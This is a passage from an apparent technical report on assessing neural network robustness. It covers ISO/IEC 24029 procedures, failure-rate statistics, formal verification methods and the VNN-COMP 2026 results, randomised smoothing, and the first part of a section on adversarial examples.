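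ISO recommends using separability and curvature only to compare models, not to assess one model in absolute terms. The remaining procedure, statistical reliability engineering, estimates the probability that a random perturbation will cause a failure.

| Procedure | What the tester measures | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in score between expected and unexpected conditions | Pass if below the threshold |
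| Targeted assessment | Share of tests that fail under a known perturbation | Pass if below the threshold |
| Separability metrics | Estimated size of the change needed to alter a decision | Comparing models |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a random perturbation causes a failure | Pass if below the threshold |
| Curvature analysis | How curved the network's output manifold is | Comparing models |

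### Three kinds of dataset

A *common dataset* resembles the data the system should meet in use, and the tester alters it automatically. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the best-known example for images, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and sensor noise, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they divided a network's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, and then averaged the 15 ratios. This gives each corruption equal weight, which is convenient for ranking networks but less useful when some corruptions are irrelevant to the intended use, as snow is likely to be for a warehouse camera.

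*Instance-level contrastive data* pair a normal version of each item with an abnormal version that should differ only in the condition under test. *Set-level contrastive data* consist of two separate collections, such as 2,000 clear photographs and 2,000 foggy ones. The collections may come from different sources and differ in size.

Separate collections are easier to gather, but they can differ in more than the condition under test. If most of the foggy photographs come from a port and most of the clear ones from a suburb, a drop in accuracy may be due to the cranes and lorries rather than the fog. ISO requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the two sets, though testers may find this hard to check. Artificial fog avoids the problem because the scene stays the same, but the tester then has to show that it resembles real fog.

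### Does a pass allow for sampling error?

For the three procedures that end in a verdict, ISO requires the team to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case and existing knowledge. The draft gives no numbers. If the team sets no threshold at the start of the project, it must set one during development, taking baseline performance into account. That is reasonable when nobody yet knows what is achievable, but it also lets a team that has already seen a drop of four points set the limit at five.

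Suppose the limit for the pedestrian network is five points, and the tester uses separate sets of 2,000 clear and 2,000 foggy photographs. Accuracy is 95% on the first and 91% on the second. The drop of four points is below the limit, so the network passes. But another 4,000 photographs would have given a slightly different drop. The standard error, which measures this variation, is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 2,000) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

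A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2.4 to 5.6 points. The true drop could therefore exceed the limit. A network with a true drop of 5.5 points would still pass this test more than a quarter of the time.

The draft's rule does not deal with this uncertainty. The network "shall be considered robust" if the *measured* drop is below the threshold, however few images the tester used. The draft mentions confidence intervals only in an example about retraining a model on resampled data, which addresses a different source of variation. ISO's older report in the series, TR 24029-1, is better on this point because it lists "an appropriate statistical test" among the four main criteria for a statistical assessment.

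A better rule would require the whole interval to lie below the threshold, and the pedestrian network would not yet pass it. With the same accuracies, the tester would need about 5,000 photographs of each kind to bring the upper end of the interval down to five points.

Paired data can narrow the interval without requiring more images. If the 2,000 foggy images are altered copies of the 2,000 clear ones, and 90 answers get worse while 10 get better, the interval runs from 3.04 to 4.96 points, and the network now passes under the stricter rule. The interval is narrower because both halves of the test contain the same easy and difficult streets.

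The draft also requires the team to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold. This can reveal a weakness that an average hides, but it needs much more data. If the tester divides the two separate sets evenly among nine kinds of street, each kind has about 220 clear and 220 foggy photographs. A measured drop of four points then has an interval from about −0.7 to 8.7, which is too wide to show whether the network meets a five-point limit.

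### Estimating very rare failures

Counting failures works badly when they are very rare. If sensor noise makes a network misread a photograph once in a billion times, a million noisy copies will probably produce no failures. Webb and colleagues instead use *adaptive multi-level splitting*, which writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones.

The tester first needs a score, s, for how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, this can be the score of the best wrong answer minus the score of the right one. A value of zero or more counts as a failure. The tester also has to choose a distribution of inputs, such as all versions of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The method then works as follows:

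1. Draw 10,000 noisy versions of the photograph and calculate s for each.
2. Find the level L₁ that only the most dangerous tenth of them reach. The probability of reaching L₁ is about 0.1.
3. Copy that tenth until there are 10,000 versions again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below L₁.
4. Find the level L₂ that a tenth of the new set reach, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
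5. Multiply the probabilities.

In symbols, if the third level is zero,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₂).

The vertical bar means "given that". Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a million, and 12 give one in a trillion. The work grows with the number of levels, whereas plain sampling needs a million times as many samples for a failure that is a million times rarer. If no failure exists, the method would never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

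They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties for which formal methods had already established the answer. The network could violate 172 of them. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the eight rarest violations, while splitting found violations of all 172 properties. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

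Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the estimate into a pass-or-fail test with a stated chance of error. Their method can work with as few as two noisy versions of the input. Each step replaces the version further from failure with a new one that is closer than it was, which roughly halves the remaining probability. Thirty-four halvings would take the probability below one in 10 billion. Because the steps are random, Tit and colleagues require 64 steps without a failure, which limits to 1% the chance of wrongly passing a network whose failure probability is at that threshold.

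The tests on ImageNet photographs set the critical probability at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). With the mildest noise, the network ResNet50 passed on 81 of 100 photographs, and the method ran the network only about 1,500 times per photograph on average. With noise three times as strong, it passed on 59. A follow-up paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), proposes a more efficient estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which show how each input affects the output.

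Passing a statistical test does not prove that a network is robust. Tit and colleagues applied their method to 225 combinations of networks and safety properties from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Even with the critical probability set to 10⁻⁵⁰, their method passed nine combinations that a formal method had not certified. They attribute these errors to even rarer failures. Random noise would practically never trigger such a failure, but an attacker might. The 1% guarantee also assumes that each replacement is effectively independent of the others, which is only approximately true after a limited number of random steps.

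Each of these probabilities applies to one photograph under a kind of noise that the tester chose, so it is not a failure rate in use. A result of 10⁻¹⁵ for sensor noise does not include the chance that the next photograph shows a pedestrian in a costume the network has never seen. Splitting works because a computer can generate and adjust noisy inputs at will, which isn't possible with real streets.

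### Weaker measures in the draft

Alongside rare-event estimation, the ISO draft suggests a much less convincing measure, *Shannon entropy*, which describes how spread out a network's predicted probabilities are. A prediction of 50% pedestrian and 50% no pedestrian has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 99% and 1% has about 0.08 bits. According to the draft, low entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

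But low entropy only means that the network is confident. If its final scores for the two answers differ by 1, the usual formula converts them to probabilities of 73% and 27%, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. Multiplying all final scores by five changes the probabilities to 99.3% and 0.7% and lowers the entropy to 0.06 bits. The higher score stays higher, so the network makes the same decisions and the same mistakes on every image, foggy or clear. Yet it would count as much more robust under the draft's measure.

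Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat errors made with high confidence as a sign that a system is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. Entropy is more useful as a warning. For example, if it rises sharply when the camera enters fog, the system might hand over to a person. The team would still need to check how often the warning appears before an error.

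The draft's other uncertainty measure, *Monte Carlo dropout*, has a similar weakness. The tester runs the same input many times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and treats stable answers as evidence of robustness. But a network can consistently give a wrong answer, and switching off parts of it is not the same as changing its input.

The draft's section on data describes cross-validation, in which the team trains the network several times, each time holding back a different part of the data for testing. Similar scores suggest that the training procedure does not depend heavily on which examples it receives. But if the dataset contains no fog, even identical scores do not show how the network performs in fog. ISO calls the method a rough estimate and suggests it for comparing algorithms.

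### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

A robustness score doesn't show how often a system will fail in use, because the tester chose the conditions. If fog makes up 2% of a car's driving, a four-point accuracy drop in fog lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.08 points. To estimate reliability in use, testers have to sample situations in the proportions in which they will occur, which engineers call the *operational profile*. Testers can include extra fog, but they then have to give each foggy result less weight.

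Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without failure. For the same claim, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total if one failure occurs and about 63,000 if two occur.

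Even a good system can easily fail such a test. A system that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer whose system fails the test might be tempted to make a small change and start again. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing each time, so if the changes make no difference, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The 95% figure therefore holds only for a plan that the team fixed in advance, or for one that accounts for repeated attempts.

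The trials must also be independent. If 30,000 frames come from 300 video clips and the frames within each clip are nearly identical, they contain little more information than 300 trials, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100. Similar clustering occurs on the road. Pan and colleagues studied how often test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019, and found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After correcting for this, they could no longer distinguish the company's apparent improvement from no change.

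Rare situations are the hardest part of the profile to test. The car spends 2% of its time in fog, so a sample of 30,000 trials contains only about 600 in fog. If none of the trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is 0.5%, which is 50 times the bound for driving as a whole.

### Ultra-high reliability and the mileage problem

The number of tests needed becomes impractical when failure can kill many people. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, they calculated, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000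 years on a single test system.

The difficulty remains even if faults are fixed as they appear. In one command and control program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units, a less than fourfold improvement that took almost 12 times as much total testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. A repair, like retraining, can also introduce a new fault, and the main way to gain confidence that it hasn't is another long run without failure.

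Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. They later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the limit often came from doubts about the test itself, such as whether its oracle could be trusted to recognise every failure. They added that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, and that many readers had wrongly believed they had set a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

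Some engineers respond that probabilities are unsuitable for describing design faults and that certification should rely on good development practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that somebody still has to show which practices make accidents rare enough, and that this is a question about probability. Their reply is persuasive because following a strict process is not direct evidence of a particular failure rate.

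Kalra and Paddock, of the US research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

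To estimate the car's death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years, because an estimate this precise requires about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the car's injury rate is below the human rate. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because the crashes that kill people may have different causes. A developer also can't add together miles from different software versions unless it can show that the versions behave alike.

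### Using earlier evidence

The 3/n rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues objected to this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and proposed a conservative form of Bayesian inference, which combines earlier beliefs with new data. They argued that good evidence about a car's design could reduce the amount of driving needed.

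A simplified example shows how much it could help. Suppose an engineer assumes that a system fails either once in 100,000 trials, which is acceptable, or once in 10,000, which is not. If the engineer is 90% sure beforehand that the system is acceptable, about 8,300 failure-free trials raise this to 95%. If the engineer starts at 50%, it takes about 33,000 failure-free trials to reach 95%, slightly more than the 3/n rule would require to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

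The saving therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence, and the result is only as reliable as that evidence. Someone who starts with no information, and treats every failure rate as equally plausible, gains very little. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they should expect only a 50% chance that the system will survive the next 1,000.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that expert judgement will continue to play an important part in claims about dependability, because certainty is rarely possible. The expert's remaining doubt can add more to the estimated chance of failure than the claimed failure rate does. An expert may be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. But unless something limits how often the system could fail if the expert is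 wrong, the overall chance of failure on a demand could be just over 5%.

Bayesian methods suit a simple shutdown program, whose code engineers can inspect line by line, better than a network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers may have good reasons to be 90% sure that the shutdown program is almost free of faults. For the network, most of their evidence comes from earlier tests, and if they use those results to set their starting confidence, they cannot count them again as new trials.

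## What can be proved about a neural network?

Formal methods can sometimes prove how a network behaves on every input in a set, including inputs that are never tested. Suppose the set contains every version of a street photograph in which each pixel is at most 1% brighter or darker. If a formal method proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every version, no sensor noise or attack within that limit can change the answer.

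The free preview of ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on these methods, covers the introduction, the definitions and the requirements on stability. ISO/IEC describes three steps:

1. *Model the system.* The team describes the network in a mathematical form that captures all its possible behaviours. For an image classifier, this is a function that turns pixel values into a label.
2. *State the requirement.* The team writes down what must hold as a statement that is either true or false, such as "changing any one pixel leaves the label 'car' unchanged".
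3. *Run the method.* The result is a proof, a counterexample or no verdict.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. "No verdict" usually means the method ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse, so it is not evidence for or against the network.

### Four properties, local and global

The standard defines four properties. The questions in the table are invented examples.

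| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the inputs change | Does the label stay "car" if the image gets slightly darker? |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the inputs change | How much can a price estimate move if the floor area is wrong by one square metre? |
| Relevance | How strongly each input affects the output, ranked against the others | Does the sky affect the label more than the car does? |
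| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states | Can the network steer an aircraft off the taxiway? |

A team can assess stability by setting a limit and checking whether the output stays within it, or by finding the largest region in which the output is stable. In both cases, ISO/IEC requires the team to define the sets of inputs and outputs and the property it expects. The team also needs to know the right answer for the region, because a stable answer can still be wrong.

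Two of the published definitions seem to contain editing errors. A note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which is backwards. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes. The draft also defined "model" as the "formal expression of a theory", but the published standard applies those words to "model checking", a method of exploring the states a system can enter.

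A *local* property concerns the neighbourhood of one input. In ISO/IEC's example, the network has correctly classified an image as a car, and the property is that it also classifies every rotation of that image by up to 5 degrees as a car. A proof would cover only that image, so each of the other car images in the test set would need its own.

A *global* property covers all possible inputs. This is realistic for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because engineers can state which values of distance, speed and similar inputs are valid. It is much harder for images, since no range of pixel values separates streets from meaningless noise. If a network's inputs can vary continuously and two of them get different answers, a tiny change somewhere between those two inputs must change the answer. Global stability therefore can't mean that small changes never alter the decision.

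### How a solver finds a proof

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the methods work. Suppose it looks at the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and reports a pedestrian if its output is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.8)

output = h₁ − h₂ − 0.48

The function max(0, x), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the original photograph, a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, so the output is 0.32 and the network reports a pedestrian. It must still report one if each value changes by up to 0.1, which means for every a in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3].

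An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines logic with arithmetic. It looks for values of a and b that break the requirement, here by making the output zero or less. ReLUs complicate the search because each can be on or off, but once the solver fixes that choice, only simple linear formulas remain. The first ReLU is always on, since 2a − b is at least 0.5. The second leaves two cases:

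- *Off*, where a + b is at most 0.8. The output is 2a − b − 0.48, which is at least 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.48 = 0.02.
- *On*, where a + b is at least 0.8. Since b is at most 0.3, a must be at least 0.5. The output is a − 2b + 0.32, which is at least 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.22.

Neither case allows an output of zero or less, so no counterexample exists and the requirement holds.

*Mixed-integer programming* treats the same question as a minimisation problem. It represents the switch with a variable z that must be 0 or 1. Writing x for a + b − 0.8, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1, the constraints are:

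h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x, h₂ ≤ 0.1z, h₂ ≤ x + 0.3(1 − z).

Setting z to 0 forces h₂ to be 0, and setting z to 1 forces h₂ to equal x. The solver then finds that the lowest possible output is 0.02. This is positive, which proves the requirement.

Each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid trying most combinations, for instance by recording why one failed and skipping others that would fail for the same reason. But the problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. This means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly, so verifiers for large networks usually approximate.

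### Intervals and the links they lose

*Abstract interpretation* represents a set of inputs by a simple shape that contains all of them and passes that shape through the network layer by layer. The simplest shape is an interval for each number.

In the example, 2a lies in [0.8, 1.2] and b lies in [0.1, 0.3], so 2a − b lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The ReLU leaves this interval unchanged. For the second unit, a + b − 0.8 lies in [−0.3, 0.1], and the ReLU cuts this to [0, 0.1]. The output therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.48 = −0.08 and 1.1 − 0 − 0.48 = 0.62.

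The interval includes negative numbers, so the method is inconclusive, even though the solver has shown that the true minimum is 0.02. The interval is too wide because its lower end combines the lowest h₁, which requires a = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires a = 0.6, and no photograph has both values of a.

The same thing happens with x − x. The answer is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1]. In a deep network, such errors can accumulate from layer to layer until the final interval is too wide to be useful.

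A *zonotope* keeps some of these links. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as the set of all points reachable from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each by an independent amount between −1 and 1. For x in [0, 1], this means writing x as 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is the unknown amount. Then x − x is exactly 0, because the two ε terms cancel.

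*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) includes a richer example, from a 2018 analyser called AI². The inputs share one source of variation, ε₁:

a = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and b = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

Using only the intervals [0, 2] for a and [1, 3] for b, we get a range of [−3, 3] for 2a − b. With the formulas, 2a − b equals 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which lies in the narrower range [−2, 2] because part of the variation shared by a and b cancels. But a zonotope cannot represent a ReLU's output exactly when the ReLU may be on or off, so the method has to enlarge the shape there.

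A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches the right verdict. Interval analysis is sound, because the interval always contains the true outputs, but the example shows that it is incomplete. Case-by-case search is both sound and complete, at least with exact arithmetic. Soundness matters more for safety, because a false proof may lead people to put a dangerous system on the road, while a missing verdict wastes time.

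### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of the strongest current tools combine approximation with case-by-case search. *Bound propagation* gives each unit upper and lower bounds that are linear formulas rather than a fixed interval, which preserves much of the unit's connection to the inputs.

For the second unit, x lies between −0.3 and 0.1. On that range, a straight line from 0 at the left end to 0.1 at the right end never falls below the ReLU. This line gives

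h₂ ≤ 0.25(a + b − 0.5).

Putting it into the output gives

output ≥ 1.75a − 1.25b − 0.355.

The right-hand side is lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, where it equals −0.03. That is better than the −0.08 from intervals but still not a proof.

The tool now *branches* by splitting the problem into two halves, one with the ReLU off and one with it on, and calculates a bound for each. The output formulas become 2a − b − 0.48 and a − 2b + 0.32, whose lowest values over the original ranges are 0.02 and 0.12. Both are positive, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the tool would drop the halves it has proved and keep splitting the others until it finished, found a counterexample or ran out of time.

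α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, refines both parts. A ReLU's lower bound can be any line αx with α between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes to get the best final bound. It also uses the condition that each split adds, such as a + b ≥ 0.8, to tighten the bounds further. Graphics processors can do this for many branches at once.

### What the best tools can solve

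Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, solved 2,679. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without branching solved 46%.

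The 94% needs some care. Almost a third of the cases come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the winner's share is 91%. Results for some of the other benchmarks vary widely:

| Task | Parameters | Cases | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
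| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner solved all of that network's cases, some of which allow only one pixel to change. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary, how much they can vary, and what operations the network performs.

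The share of solved cases also differs from the share of ordinary images for which a network is provably robust, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases. A better measure of robustness is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that small changes would not alter the classification. One network in the competition, trained to make proofs easier, classified 83.5% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset correctly. When each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255, its certified accuracy was 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8 steps had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Provable robustness to larger changes came with many more mistakes on unaltered images.

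### Randomised smoothing

Another method, *randomised smoothing*, needs no access to the network's internal workings, so it suits networks that are too large for bound propagation. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee covers that answer and does not extend to the network's answer to a single clean image.

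Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each colour value, and the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change to the image shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

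For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58. The formula works because altering the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. After a change of length r, the winning answer's probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Here that is about 91% for a change of 0.25 and 63% for a change of 0.5. The probability could fall to 50% only if the change reached about 0.58.

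The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester has to estimate it from a sample. By the 3/n rule, if 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 99%. The radius of 0.58 has the same 95% confidence, and raising that confidence to 99.9% takes about 690 unanimous copies. The radius grows slowly with extra samples. At 95% confidence, 30,000 unanimous copies support a p of at least 99.99%, which increases the radius only to 0.93.

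Although it relies on sampling, this claim is stronger than an estimate of how often random noise causes a failure. If the bound on p is right, no change within the radius can alter the vote, even one chosen by an attacker.

The same radius can allow a large or small change to each value, depending on how the change is spread. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.58 allows a single value to change by more than half the full range. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is only 0.0015 per value, less than half of one step on a 0–255 scale. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the image, so p tends to fall.

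### What a proof leaves out

Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. One entry, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when its sampling finds no violation, an approach its developer describes as unsound.

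False proofs are particularly hard to catch because they look just like true ones unless a tool finds a counterexample. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a counterexample only if it worked on the actual network. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the overall winner proved 123. The benchmark's creators had already removed almost all cases with known counterexamples, so the results offer little way to check the other 77. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect score deserves little weight for now. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

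Computer arithmetic causes a further gap, because many verifiers calculate as if numbers had unlimited precision, whereas computers round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives 1. A network can therefore give different answers on different processors when an input is close to a decision boundary. The competition deals with this by checking counterexamples with one fixed software version. If a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. That rule is sensible for a contest, but a proof about a product should allow for rounding on the actual hardware, since ISO/IEC's first step calls for a model of *all* the system's behaviours. PyRAT can account for rounding on ordinary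 processors.

Even a correct proof may cover changes that matter little. Most proofs allow each pixel to vary independently by a small amount, which describes sensor noise reasonably well but not fog, a new camera angle or a pedestrian with an umbrella. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark models camera movement using detailed 3D scans of rooms. The winner solved 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark turns each movement into a range of values for every pixel, and these ranges also allow many images that no camera movement would produce. This probably makes larger movements much harder to verify, and the same would apply to ISO/IEC's 5-degree rotation.

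Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several tools solved all 72 cases. The proofs cover a realistic slant only if the second network can generate it.

Each local proof applies to a single image, so a claim about future images is still statistical. Certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images has a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way, if future images come from the same source. A system could run the verifier on each new image, but some cases take minutes, which is too slow for a moving car.

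### Transformers and language models

ISO/IEC describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network but acknowledges problems with scale. Those problems are severe for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention mechanism weighs parts of the input against each other by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A verifier therefore has to bound the product of two varying numbers, which is harder than bounding a ReLU, a simple function of one number.

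If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and at most k. When q is 0.9 and k is 0.1, the product is 0.09, so the first bound is very loose and the second is nearly exact. An earlier method always used the same bound. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two bounds and adjust the mixture to get the strongest final result.

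They tested the method on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The largest had six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In 1,400 tasks, the verifier searched for the largest change to a single word that provably left the classification the same. For the six-layer models, the new method could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the older method. But Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is at "a very early stage".

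A "change" here means a shift in the list of numbers that represents the word. The proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's numbers lie within the certified distance, and a counterexample may not correspond to any real word. The safeNLP results are similarly limited because the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that first turns each sentence into the numbers the classifier takes as input.

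Researchers have verified parts of the computation in larger language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using five text samples. The bounds apply to how strongly the model attends to parts of its input and do not limit what it might write.

Memory is one practical obstacle to verifying large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound-propagation software keeps all the weights and bound coefficients on a single processor. They adapt methods from the training of large models to split them across several processors. This should allow larger networks to be verified, but it does not make the bounds tighter.

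A more basic obstacle is the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model would, in the worst case, have to try every sequence to prove a property of all of them. A proof is feasible only if the inputs have a structure that a short set of rules can describe. A team might manage such a proof for a model that reads dates in a fixed format, but an open-ended chatbot accepts any text.

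## How is a system tested against inputs chosen to make it fail?

A tester who can't prove that a network is safe within some limit can try to break it instead, usually by searching for adversarial examples. These often differ from ordinary inputs too slightly for a person to notice. The search uses the network's mathematics, so it can find failures that no realistic amount of random testing would reveal.

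### Why random noise misses the worst case

A hypothetical classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, every change raises the score, for a total increase of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If a tester instead picks the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03.

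The chance that random changes move the score even half as far as the attacker can is below 1 in 10⁵⁰. The gap widens with more inputs, because the worst case grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical random case grows only in proportion to its square root. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the worst case would be about 388 times as large as the typical random case.

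Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why image classifiers are fragile, and tried training on random noise as a remedy. A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images after ordinary training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise, depending on the type of noise. Training on adversarial images reduced this to 17.9%.

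Their explanation is probably too simple for deep networks. It assumes that the output is nearly linear around each image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output is less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones. Even if the explanation is wrong, random noise was a poor substitute for an attack.

### Two gradient attacks

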